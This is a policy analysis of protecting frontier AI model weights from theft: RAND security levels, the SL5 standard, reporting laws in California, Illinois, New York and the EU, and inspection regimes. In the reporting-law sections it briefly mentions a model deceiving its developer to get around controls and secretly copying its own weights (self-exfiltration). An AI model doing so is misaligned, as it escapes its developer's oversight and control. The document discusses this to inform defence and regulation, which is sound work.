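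A thief can also get in through a supplier. RAND cites a backdoor discovered in March 2024 in xz, a free compression program, and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. RAND's benchmark covers everything the developer buys, including the air conditioners. At SL4 the developer audits the code inside its hardware, and at SL5 it uses only products it made itself or got from an extremely reliable source, which excludes most of the market. There is also an enormous amount to check, since leading developers can have up to billions of lines of code, according to a proposal from the American think tank IFP by Sella Nevo, who worked on the RAND report. Thiergart thinks there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so other defences would have to make up for weak parts.

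### Vetting and test attacks

Background checks and monitoring aim to catch employees whom a spy service has planted, bribed or threatened. RAND adds an insider-threat programme at SL3 and occasional employee integrity tests at SL4. These measures are hard to apply in a field that hires worldwide. Thiergart reports that a very high share of technical staff aren't US citizens and that government clearances take too long for the industry. She also thinks that dividing information into sealed compartments, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much.

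Test attacks show which defences fail. At SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to designs and code, and permission to play the part of an insider. At SL4, the testers actually try to take the weights. The developer has to pay for the tests and give up some secrecy, because the testers learn its weak points. Commercial testers can't reproduce everything a spy service does, so IFP proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack the most important AI systems with their own methods.

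### From SL1 to SL5

Each level of RAND's benchmarks includes the measures of the levels below it. The benchmarks are the experts' rough minimum for each level and aren't a full standard. The table shows some of them.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted where possible, mostly in ordinary cloud data centres | Servers only, with a watch on copies | Central store on dedicated machines | Isolated store, hardware cap on output, confidential computing | Network cut off from the outside world |
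| Access | Relevant groups of staff, with a log | Relevant development team, with hardware security keys | Copy-resistant interface, approval by several people | Special hardware for every outside interface | Supervision for everyone |
| Suppliers | Check of reputation | Review of each supplier's security | Same standard as the developer's own | Audited hardware code | In-house or extremely reliable sources only |
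| Tests | Internal review once a year | Outside review, rewards for reported flaws | Elite outside team that also plays insiders | Attempts to steal the weights | Active search for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers | None specified | None specified | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL1 and SL2 mostly consist of ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. From SL3 on, the developer has to assume that the attacker is already inside or knows of a flaw that nobody else does. SL4 requires sacrificing much more convenience and efficiency, and the experts began to disagree seriously at this level about which measures are worthwhile.

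The last row refers to complete defences, each of which should work even if the others fail. If a skilled attacker beats any one layer half the time, the attacker gets through two layers one time in four, and eight layers one time in 256. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent. A single administrator with the keys to all eight layers, or a flaw in software that they all use, can defeat all of them.

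At SL5, RAND makes an exception for weights that serve customers. They don't have to be on the isolated network, because customers couldn't reach them there. RAND instead recommends developing sealed devices that would hold the weights and answer requests without ever releasing them. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible for the time being, and expected that reaching it would take help from national-security agencies.

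### The first SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, turns that top level into detailed requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a collaboration among more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, chip suppliers and national-security officials. MATS, a research training programme, says the wider effort includes over 100 specialists and that the team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

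This first revision supplements NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and an organisation's skills, because a developer can't add these quickly in an emergency. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, developers have to start now if they want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Later revisions will add the remaining controls, building on the US government's existing rules for classified cloud systems.

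The standard puts all machines with access to protected information inside "Red Zones", which follow the construction rules for rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Red Zones have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, normally no windows, and double doors that let one person through at a time. The standard bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls inside them. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Shielding keeps in radio emissions, from which a nearby attacker could reconstruct data. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

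The network inside has no outside connection. Within it, the weights sit in even more isolated "Weight Enclaves", where the developer trains, runs, fine-tunes and studies its models. Programmers must write and test code elsewhere and have it cryptographically signed before an enclave will run it. A hardware cap limits how much data can leave, though the standard doesn't set a number. The standard assumes that the weights are far larger than the outputs the developer needs, and calls for other controls where they aren't. To save capacity, it suggests removing a model's written reasoning from its answers, or combining results before sending them out.

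Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Data too large for the capped link moves between enclaves on encrypted drives. This rules out the usual way of splitting a training run between two sites, in which the sites exchange corrections to the weights after every step. For the trillion-parameter model, sending one set of corrections at 16 bits each would take 185 days over a 1-megabit-per-second link. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists this problem as a key open question.

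The chips need a built-in identity, memory that the host computer can't read, encrypted links to other chips and protection against tampering. They must also run only firmware the manufacturer has signed. A chip company has to include these features before it sends the design to the factory, so developers depend on decisions their suppliers make long before a chip goes on sale. The drafters don't know whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

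*SL5 Standard for AI Security* sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Custodians of the weights, who are at the highest level, repeat their background check every 13 months and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Every operation on the weights requires at least one custodian and a second person. The background checks use a private version of the American government's clearance form, without access to government records. The standard acknowledges that such vetting is inherently limited and that developers may need the government's help. It does not settle how to screen foreign staff or whether monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

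The standard gives no figure for lost productivity. It aims for rules that are "productivity-optimised" for AI companies, but describes some requirements as significant departures from current practice. To preserve speed, it lets models outside the enclaves write and run experimental code in confined environments without a full human review. It still leaves open how low the output cap has to be and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and the cost depends heavily on both.

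Customers on the internet can't reach a network without outside connections, so a developer that sells a model online would have to run it somewhere less secure. In 2025 Thiergart asked whether a developer could keep running models at SL5 at all. For now, SL5 looks most useful for models that stay inside the company.

### How far developers have got

Public estimates of developers' current security are few and rest on personal judgement. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few possibly starting on SL4 and some much lower. She noted that this was her own assessment and that nobody had stated it publicly. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, put frontier developers at roughly SL3 without giving a basis. Developers may have improved by most of a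 level between the two estimates, or the difference may only reflect how each estimate was rounded.

There is some firmer evidence for individual measures. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a February 2026 report in which Anthropic describes letting only approved programs run, an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but does so in the network, whereas SL4 requires doing it in hardware. Yet Anthropic had failures that spring, including the contractor access that let outsiders use Mythos. Reviewing suppliers' security is an SL2 measure, so a company can have some SL4 measures and still fall short on more basic ones, which a single number for the whole company hides.

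Developers' own commitments are too vague to compare easily with these estimates. OpenAI's framework requires extra security during development for any model that has reached, or is likely to reach, its "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never releases it. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the details of that security were vague or missing as of mid-2026. Anthropic publishes a security roadmap, which the essay credits with showing how far the company is from its security goals for the next year or so. The essay recommends that developers go further and protect their riskiest internal models, such as versions that do not refuse requests, against at least OC4 attackers, the class that includes many foreign intelligence agencies.

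Google DeepMind's plan was more specific and less ambitious. According to an older IFP account, which may no longer match the current plan, the company would move to SL2 for models that substantially help someone cause mass casualties. If developers already meet SL3, keeping that promise requires nothing new. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's promise would require, though it might be a great deal.

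### Can anything stop a determined state?

Some experts who spoke to RAND believed no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Others thought SL3 was already enough against any attacker.

Sceptics have plenty of examples, including American intelligence agencies' loss of some of their own hacking tools. Attackers also reached Iran's nuclear programme, and RAND cites a report that a mole working for the Dutch helped them. A defender has to block every route, possibly including some it has never heard of, because an attacker needs only one that works. Attacking also seems to cost less than defending. RAND's top class of operation costs up to $1 billion, whereas IFP expects full-scale SL5 data centres to need tens of billions, though much of that would presumably buy computing that a developer needs anyway. IFP wants the government to own these sites because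 it doubts that anyone will build them without state support.

A sceptic can add that companies won't adopt the strictest measures, but will install something cheaper and treat it as equivalent. A cap on outgoing data enforced in the network instead of in hardware could be a first step towards SL4, or it could be one of these substitutes.

The sceptics are probably right about the extreme case, in which a leading state spends years and a billion dollars on a model that millions of people use online. RAND defines SL5 as only a plausible defence against such an attack. But most attacks, even by states, are much smaller. According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, at up to $10 million each, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer that reaches SL4 can likely stop most OC4 operations. A state that still wants the weights then has to make them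 one of its few top priorities and may have to spend up to a hundred times as much.

A slower transfer also gives the defender more time to notice it. Suppose the defender has a 2% chance each day of noticing a theft in progress. A two-hour transfer has about a 0.2% chance of discovery, but a 93-day transfer has an 85% chance. If the defender cuts the link on day 40, the thief has 43% of the file, which may not run at all. Delay helps even if nobody notices the theft. If a developer replaces its model after six months, a thief who needs three months to copy it loses half of the model's time at the frontier. Thiergart makes a similar argument about cost. She isn't sure the industry can reach SL5 in time, but she is sure it can make attacks much more expensive.

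This argument depends on which defences the developer buys. RAND notes that a state needs few extra resources for one more attack with tools it already has, so another layer of widely used commercial software may be almost no obstacle. A physical cap on outgoing data or an unusual building forces the state to do new work for a single target. These measures also take the longest to build. SL5's drafters are aiming for 2028 at the earliest, so a law requiring it in 2026 would be premature, but SL3 and the parts of SL4 that developers have begun to install are within reach.

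## What developers must report about weight security

No American law requires a developer to reach SL3, or any other level of protection, for its weights. Depending on the jurisdiction, existing laws instead require a developer to publish a plan for protecting its weights, follow that plan, or report a theft. These duties are separate, so a developer can meet one while failing another, for example by publishing a detailed plan and then ignoring it. A developer that follows its plan fully could still have its weights stolen.

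### The federal duty that lapsed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the broadest American attempt to impose reporting duties. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, their safety tests, "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the physical and digital measures that protected those weights. Commerce started with a mandatory survey in January 2024, and that September it proposed a rule requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

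A company would have come under the rule if it carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, planned one within six months, or acquired a very large computing cluster. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, the company would email Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. The email only had to identify the activity. The bureau would reply with questions, including some about the weights, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would get another 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

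The bureau couldn't publish the answers unless the President decided that secrecy was harming the national defence. The bureau wanted to know which models were secure enough for defence suppliers to use, and whether the government needed to act on the others. But the draft set no security standard and gave the bureau no specific power to order a developer to fix a weakness.

The burden looked modest, since the bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time. The think-tank analyst Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the draft rule's reliance on computing thresholds, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

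Commerce hadn't finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Two months later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had told Commerce to write the rule. Developers appear never to have started filing the quarterly reports. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

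### What three states require

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework's required topics include "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

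SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats that clause word for word. Neither state defines "unreleased". A model that millions of people use online has been released in the everyday sense, even if its weights haven't been. The clause makes more sense if it covers all secret weights, but a developer could read it as covering only models that the public can't yet use, and leave its main product out of the plan.

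The Illinois act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The duty to comply gives the framework some legal force, but the developer still decides what to promise. A framework that commits to either SL2 or SL4 measures would satisfy the clause. This part of the act takes effect on 1 January 2028, a date that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also gives. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* overstates the duty by describing the law as requiring safeguards against theft, and dates it a year too early, from 1 January 2027.

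Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks can also lead them to write vaguer ones. Suppose one developer promises a hardware cap on outgoing data by June and installs it in September, while another promises "appropriate technical safeguards" and installs no cap. The first has broken its framework, but the second probably hasn't. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, so it may not deter anyone. A public finding that the company broke its promise could matter more, and its lawyers can avoid that risk by removing the deadline from the framework.

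In California, a developer must report unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out), as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death, bodily injury" or certain other harm (law quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Illinois has nearly the same wording.

If a spy service copied a developer's best model and kept the theft secret, the developer would not normally have to tell either state. It would have to report the theft only if someone later died or was injured as a result and the developer learned of the connection. On the known facts, the intrusion at Fireworks AI, in which outsiders reached customers' incomplete weights, would not have required a report either. Illinois makes one exception, for a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in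 a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt. The exception might cover a model that secretly copied its own weights to an outside system.

New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. Under the earlier wording, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a reportable incident could be an event that increased the risk of critical harm through "compromise or release of model weights", so a theft could have been reportable before anyone was hurt. On 27 March 2026 the governor signed amendments she had negotiated, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They brought the act closer to California's, according to the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, so the condition about death or injury probably now applies in New York too. The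 act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The three states also differ in who receives the reports and how soon they are due. California requires developers to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Illinois requires reports to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. New York also allows 72 hours and is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.

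An Illinois report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The state can pass it to the federal government, and from 2029 the emergency management agency must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. The act doesn't require officials to warn other developers.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring adequate cybersecurity for models that pose a systemic risk and for the buildings and machines that hold them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 spells out what this can mean. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while those that refuse, as Meta did, have to show it in some other way.

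A signatory to the code names the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders and any others it expects. This roughly corresponds to SL3, and developers largely decide for themselves whether to plan for a foreign spy service. The code lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as encryption, limits on physical access and an internal register of every device and place where the weights are stored. A signatory can substitute others that achieve the same goal. Models less capable than a published one are exempt.

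The signatory sends its framework, and a report on each model, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The public gets at most a summary. If a serious cybersecurity breach involves "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters", the signatory has five days to report it. Self-exfiltration means the model copies itself out. The code lists such breaches separately from deaths and injuries, so it apparently covers a theft that causes neither, which California's law does not.

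The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That month it sent requests for information on security. One advantage of such requests over fixed reports is that officials can ask about a newly discovered weakness without waiting for the next filing.

### Bills in Congress

A federal bill would close the gap that the states leave. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a developer seven days to tell the Commerce Department about theft of its weights or unauthorised access to them, even if nobody was hurt. The developer would also have to report an attempted theft that it thinks had "a credible prospect" of success, and a near miss in which only luck prevented an incident.

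The reporting period begins when the developer knows of the event or reasonably believes that it happened. Fireworks AI took 35 days to get from noticing misused credentials to confirming that outsiders had reached weights. A developer in that position could argue that it didn't yet have a reasonable belief for much of that time. To encourage earlier reports, the bill directs Commerce to accept incomplete ones and lets developers add to them. Fireworks itself probably wouldn't have had to report, since the bill covers companies that train or substantially modify a model and doesn't mention those that store one for somebody else. A partial file may also fall outside the bill's definition of weights, which requires enough to reproduce or run the model.

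The bill bars federal, state and local agencies from using a report to regulate the developer that sent it or take enforcement action against it. They could still use it to respond to a threat or to punish a breach of the reporting duty. This trades some accountability for candour, which looks reasonable for thefts, because a developer that expects a report to be used against it has a strong reason to decide that nothing reportable happened. The penalty for failing to report is far larger than under state laws. It can reach $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a report that arrives 30 days late could cost $60 million.

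One weakness is that many people could read these reports. Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of them, within 48 hours if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It could also share them with intelligence and law-enforcement agencies.

The bill wouldn't replace the Illinois duties if it passed. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law also requires independent audits, and this bill doesn't.

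S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, could require developers to hand over their weights as well as report on them. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give officials little information about stolen files. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Law | Publish a plan for the weights | Follow the plan | Report a theft | Deadline |
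|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Only after death, injury or certain other harm | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Probably only after death or injury | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2028 | From January 2028 | From January 2027, only after death or injury | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | Sent to the AI Office, summary at most for the public | Yes | Yes | 5 days |
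| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed | No | No | Yes, and credible attempts | 7 days |

### What officials could do with the reports

The simplest benefit of reporting is that officials would learn which companies hold weights worth stealing and whom to call about them. Members of Congress now write letters to find out. In September 2026, Khanna wrote to five companies asking them to disclose every known attempt on their weights. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require them to report much the same information as attempts happen.

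Officials could also warn other companies. Suppose that a spy service tries the same method on five developers, one after another, and each has a 20% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 67%. Without reports, the developer that noticed may be the only one that benefits. If it tells an agency and the agency tells the others, they can check their own machines. A warning after seven days doesn't help a victim that lost a terabyte in two hours, but it can help companies that the thief hasn't reached yet, and it could cut short a slow transfer through a capped link.

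This benefit depends on reports of attempted thefts and of thefts that hurt nobody, which the state laws mostly don't require. Those laws have a different purpose. According to the preamble of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, reporting lets the government monitor models in case dangerous capabilities emerge. That is a sensible aim, but a reporting system designed for it won't necessarily reveal that weights have been stolen.

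Reports could also show officials which developers have weaker security than others. Commerce's draft suited this purpose because the bureau could have asked every company the same questions and compared the answers. The state frameworks are harder to compare because each developer chooses its own structure and level of detail. Developers can also redact anything that would endanger their security, which may well include how they guard their weights. In Illinois, the published version must describe what kind of information was removed and why. Even a clear comparison would have limited use, because officials can advise a developer with weak security or decline to buy from it, but none of the three states lets them order it to move from SL2 to SL3.

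### Stale reports and few readers

A filing can be out of date soon after a company submits it. Under the Commerce draft, a company could answer the bureau's questions on 31 May and move its weights to a less secure site on 1 June. Its next notification would be due on 15 July. If the bureau sent its questions that day, the answers would be due on 14 August, 74 days after the move. Weekly reports would be more current, but they would take more work to write and might go unread.

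Developers can also write answers that are accurate but nearly useless. "We encrypt our weights and restrict access to authorised staff" could describe a company with 20 authorised people or one with 2,000. Officials need enough expertise to ask for the missing details. Even a precise answer is still the company's own account and may be wrong.

The number of people needed to review filings depends on whether developers must file for each company or for each model. Quarterly filings from 15 companies would total 60 a year, which a small team of specialists could handle. But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Quarterly filings on 200 models would total 800 a year, or about three every working day. An emergency office that mostly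 prepares for floods and fires would struggle to hire qualified reviewers, particularly since developers want to hire the same people. Illinois does, however, charge large developers for the cost of running its system.

The more serious worry is that the reports would help a thief. Some details are fairly harmless, such as a developer's use of confidential computing. But a thief could use a list of the 20 people with access to the weights to choose whom to bribe, and an account of a missing defence to choose where to attack. If one agency collects these details from every developer, a spy service could get them all by breaking into that agency instead of each developer. In 2024 Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

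### A break-in at a reporting system

Something close to this happened in January 2024. The Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) was a website where American chemical plants reported to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The plants had to say which dangerous chemicals they held and how much of each, where they were vulnerable to terrorists, and how they planned to protect themselves. They also submitted personal details of workers and visitors so that officials could check them for links to terrorism. These files would have been very useful to somebody planning to attack a plant.

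On 19 January CISA issued an emergency directive telling other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti remote-access devices. Between 23 and 26 January an intruder got into a device of this type that served CSAT and installed a hidden program for sending commands to the device.

In June CISA notified the plants that the intruder might have gained access to their chemical surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans, personnel submissions and user accounts. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had copied data or moved beyond the Ivanti device. The files were encrypted, and CISA believed the intruder couldn't reach the keys from the device. Its notices did not name the intruder.

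CISA established that an intruder got into a device at the edge of the system. Nobody has shown that the intruder obtained any files, but CISA could not rule out that some were read. The lack of any trace of copying is somewhat reassuring, though less so if the intruder was skilled enough to remove the traces. The encryption is more reassuring because it would have protected the files even if CISA's investigators missed something. The critics are still right that a government reporting system is a target, and that CISA, which is responsible for others' cybersecurity, could not keep an intruder out of its own system.

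Two features of CSAT made the risk larger than it had to be. Congress had let the chemical-security programme expire in July 2023, ending the plants' duty to file, but CSAT still held their old files six months later. The system was also reachable from the internet, which was convenient for thousands of plants. A reporting system for about 15 AI developers doesn't need to be online, because an official could collect the reports by hand.

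Old reports are also somewhat less dangerous for weights than for chemicals, because much of what they describe changes sooner. A chemical plant can't move, so a five-year-old description of its fences may still be accurate, whereas a developer changes its software constantly and can move its weights in an afternoon. But a developer's buildings, suppliers and senior staff change much more slowly, and a foreign intelligence agency could use information about those for years.

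### Collecting less, and reading it on site

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a confidential national database that would ask developers only for the information its purposes require, most of which they already have. Developers would check their entries twice a year and could group related models into families. The paper compares the database to existing registers of drugs, chemicals and nuclear materials.

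The proposed "minimal" registration still requires quite a lot of information, including the model's size, the computation and data used to train it, an outline of its architecture and a description of the security standards that protect it. Developers would register a model only when they were about to deploy it publicly, so the register would miss checkpoints and internal models, which a thief may want just as much.

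The statement that large developers must file in Illinois from January 2027 is much shorter. It lists the company's names, addresses and main owners, and three people whom officials can contact. Their phone numbers would be useful for sending an urgent warning. The statement doesn't describe how the company protects its weights or even list its models. An intruder who stole all these statements would learn little that isn't already public, apart from the phone numbers.

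A register for weight security could add a few general facts to this, such as the model families a developer holds and the security level it claims for each. These facts would be enough to identify a company that claims only SL2 for its best model, but a thief could not learn from them which SL3 measures the company had failed to install.

The detailed account can stay with the developer. Officials would visit, read the full security plan in a room at the company and leave with a short conclusion instead of a copy. Illinois already lets developers set similar limits on the auditors it will require from 2028, by making them read documents on the premises and forbidding them to copy documents or take notes. The EU code's register of storage places also stays inside the company, so officials could consult it there without creating a second list.

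This arrangement costs more in travel, and officials can't search every developer's plan at once. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used device, an agency that keeps only its conclusions would have to call each developer to ask whether it is affected, whereas an agency with all the plans on file could find the affected companies in minutes. Calling 15 developers would take a morning, provided they can all be reached.

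Developers can't wait for an inspector's visit to report a theft, but the first alert doesn't need much detail. It could give the time, the model affected and a person to call, and investigators could collect the technical evidence at the company. The agency could delete its copy of the alert after a fixed period and leave the full record with the developer. Illinois already requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which preserves the evidence without putting every company's secrets in one government database.

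## What inspection adds to self-reporting

However often a developer reports on its security, officials in Washington get only its own account, and they can't tell from there whether it is accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper with contributors from more than 20 organisations, finds that outsiders in general lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are true. In an inspection, someone from outside the company visits it and checks whether its account is accurate.

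*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, contains the most detailed design for this. They studied how American regulators and industry bodies enforce security rules in fields such as nuclear power and health care, then sketched a hypothetical regime for AI called SAFE-AI. Congress would have to create it by law. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would become a regulator with its own inspectors, and a five-member board appointed by the President would make the major decisions.

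### From registration to penalty

Under SAFE-AI, a developer first registers its models and estimates how much computation it used to train them. The regulator then assigns the developer to a tier. Tier 1 covers training above 10²⁶ operations, so it would include the developer of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which used 1.2 × 10²⁶. Tier 2 covers 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations and requires an annual audit. Developers below that are in Tier 3 and certify their own compliance with a basic set of controls.

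A Tier 1 developer next looks for weaknesses in its systems, suppliers and staff practices and writes a security plan. Some of the rules the plan must meet specify which controls to install and how. Mitch and colleagues suggest setting these prescriptive rules at roughly SL3. They would aim for SL3 to SL4 with the rules that leave the method to the developer and set only a result, such as preventing sophisticated state hackers from accessing, copying out or tampering with the weights.

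Officials review the plan, approve it and then visit. They look at the buildings and access controls, interview security staff, engineers and executives, and have employees walk them through processes such as a training run. If the plan allows 20 people to read the weight file, an inspector can check the list of accounts and might find 60, which the plan alone would not show.

Testers from the NSA or CISA, who already offer free tests to defence contractors, would also attack the developer's systems. These attacks can show that the developer's plan was inadequate even if a site visit shows that the developer followed it.

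Between visits, the developer reports serious security incidents within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. It also submits automatic network scans and quarterly figures on lesser incidents, including how quickly staff noticed them. Inspectors use this information to decide which developers to visit more often. Employees can report violations confidentially, which may be the only way to discover falsified records.

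A developer that fails an inspection gets a list of faults and a deadline for each, for example 30 days for a critical fault and 90 for a moderate one, with monthly calls to check progress. It faces fines if it misses the deadlines. Mitch and colleagues suggest $100,000 to $500,000 for moderate violations such as late paperwork, and at least $10 million for critical ones, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the developer fixes the problem.

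They also suggest capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%, which weakens the daily penalty. A company with $500 million in revenue would reach its $10 million cap on the first day of a critical violation, so further delay would add no fines. A company with $20 billion in revenue could accrue daily fines for another 78 days. The regulator's power to halt training or deployment until the developer fixes the fault is probably the stronger threat, since a company racing its competitors loses more from a month's standstill than from either fine.

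Mitch and colleagues also describe three lighter options. The government could make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, the industry could certify its own members, or government and industry could cooperate on standards and intelligence. Mitch and colleagues rate SAFE-AI highest for security and likely compliance, but also consider it the heaviest burden on companies. These ratings are their judgement, informed by the record of other industries.

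### What auditors found in other industries

The paper counts seven American regimes in its comparison, although its list of cases has eight entries. It also draws on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few of the interviewees worked for an AI developer at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration was taking over.

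A more important limit of the study is that there is little public data on how secure the firms under these regimes are, so Mitch and colleagues could not confidently say which regime produces the best security. They could mostly see whether firms followed the rules, and a firm that follows every rule may still lose its secrets if the rules are poor.

The evidence against relying on self-attestation of compliance is fairly strong. The Defense Department at first let contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently have the required controls. The faults included missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password) and poor protection of sensitive information. The department now requires many contractors to have an independent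 assessment before they can win a contract.

Similarly, in the early years of HIPAA, the law that protects patients' health records, the health department relied mainly on self-assessments and rarely audited organisations without a complaint or a known breach. When it began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found widespread non-compliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

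Neither result gives a failure rate that applies to AI developers, which have far more money and security staff than a small clinic or parts supplier. The firms could have reported inaccurately without being dishonest. Suppose a company has 200 security controls, each with a 5% chance of having lapsed without anyone noticing. The chance that all 200 are working is then about one in 28,000. A manager who signs a statement that they all work will almost certainly be wrong, even if the manager sincerely believes it.

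An outside check can also be wrong. Shops and banks that handle payment cards have to meet a standard written by the card industry, and part of the check is an automatic scan for known weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues cite independent tests in which some scanners did not consistently detect known flaws, so firms with significant weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Suppose half of 100 firms are insecure, and a scanner passes every secure firm and 40% of the insecure ones. It would pass 70 firms, 20 of them insecure, and customers may trust those 20 more than they would without the certificate.

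The Department of Homeland Security set 18 security goals for chemical plants and worked with each plant on its own plan. But a 2020 review found that the department hadn't reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and some plants said it no longer applied to them. Even a perfect inspection could therefore show only that a plant was secure by 2009 standards.

Reliability standards for American electricity companies were once voluntary, and some companies didn't fully follow them. After the blackout of 2003, the largest in the American grid's history, Congress gave the industry body power to penalise companies that broke the standards. Even then, the industry wrote fairly lenient rules. A government review in 2019 found that the rules didn't fully cover recommended cybersecurity practices.

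Nuclear plants face the toughest regime of the group. Operators must report security events and performance figures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. The commission publishes its enforcement actions and can revoke a plant's licence to operate. Inspectors also stage mock attacks, in which a team tries to get past the guards. These test the fences, alarms and people together, whereas a checklist covers them one at a time. A plant that knows the date can put its best guards on duty, so passing shows what it can do when it is ready.

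### What a sample can miss

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything. Suppose that 10 of a developer's 200 controls have failed and an inspector picks 20 at random. The chance that the first working control drops out of consideration doesn't matter here, only the chance that all 20 picks avoid the 10 failures. This is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34,

with one factor for each failed control, giving the chance that it is among the 180 the inspector doesn't check. The inspector therefore has about a 34% chance of finding nothing wrong. To bring this below 5%, the inspector would have to check 51 controls.

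Even a successful inspection misses most of the failed controls. On average, the inspector finds one of the ten, and the chance of finding all ten is about one in 120 billion. If the developer repairs only what the inspector found, about nine failed controls remain, and a thief may need only one. If only one control has failed, the inspector misses it nine times out of ten.

Extra layers of defence help less than one might hope. If the ten failures are spread at random over four layers of 50 controls each, a rough picture of an SL4 system, there is an 80% chance that every layer contains at least one. Not every failure lets a thief through a layer, but an inspector who checks only a sample of controls would struggle to tell whether a developer's failures are harmless or together open a path through every layer.

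Random sampling is better at measuring how careful a company is. A developer with failures in 100 of its 200 controls will almost never pass a check of 20. The regulator can also make one failure trigger a full check of all 200 controls, so a 66% chance of finding at least one failure becomes a 66% chance of finding all of them. If the faults persist, four independent samples a year have about a 1% chance of missing them all.

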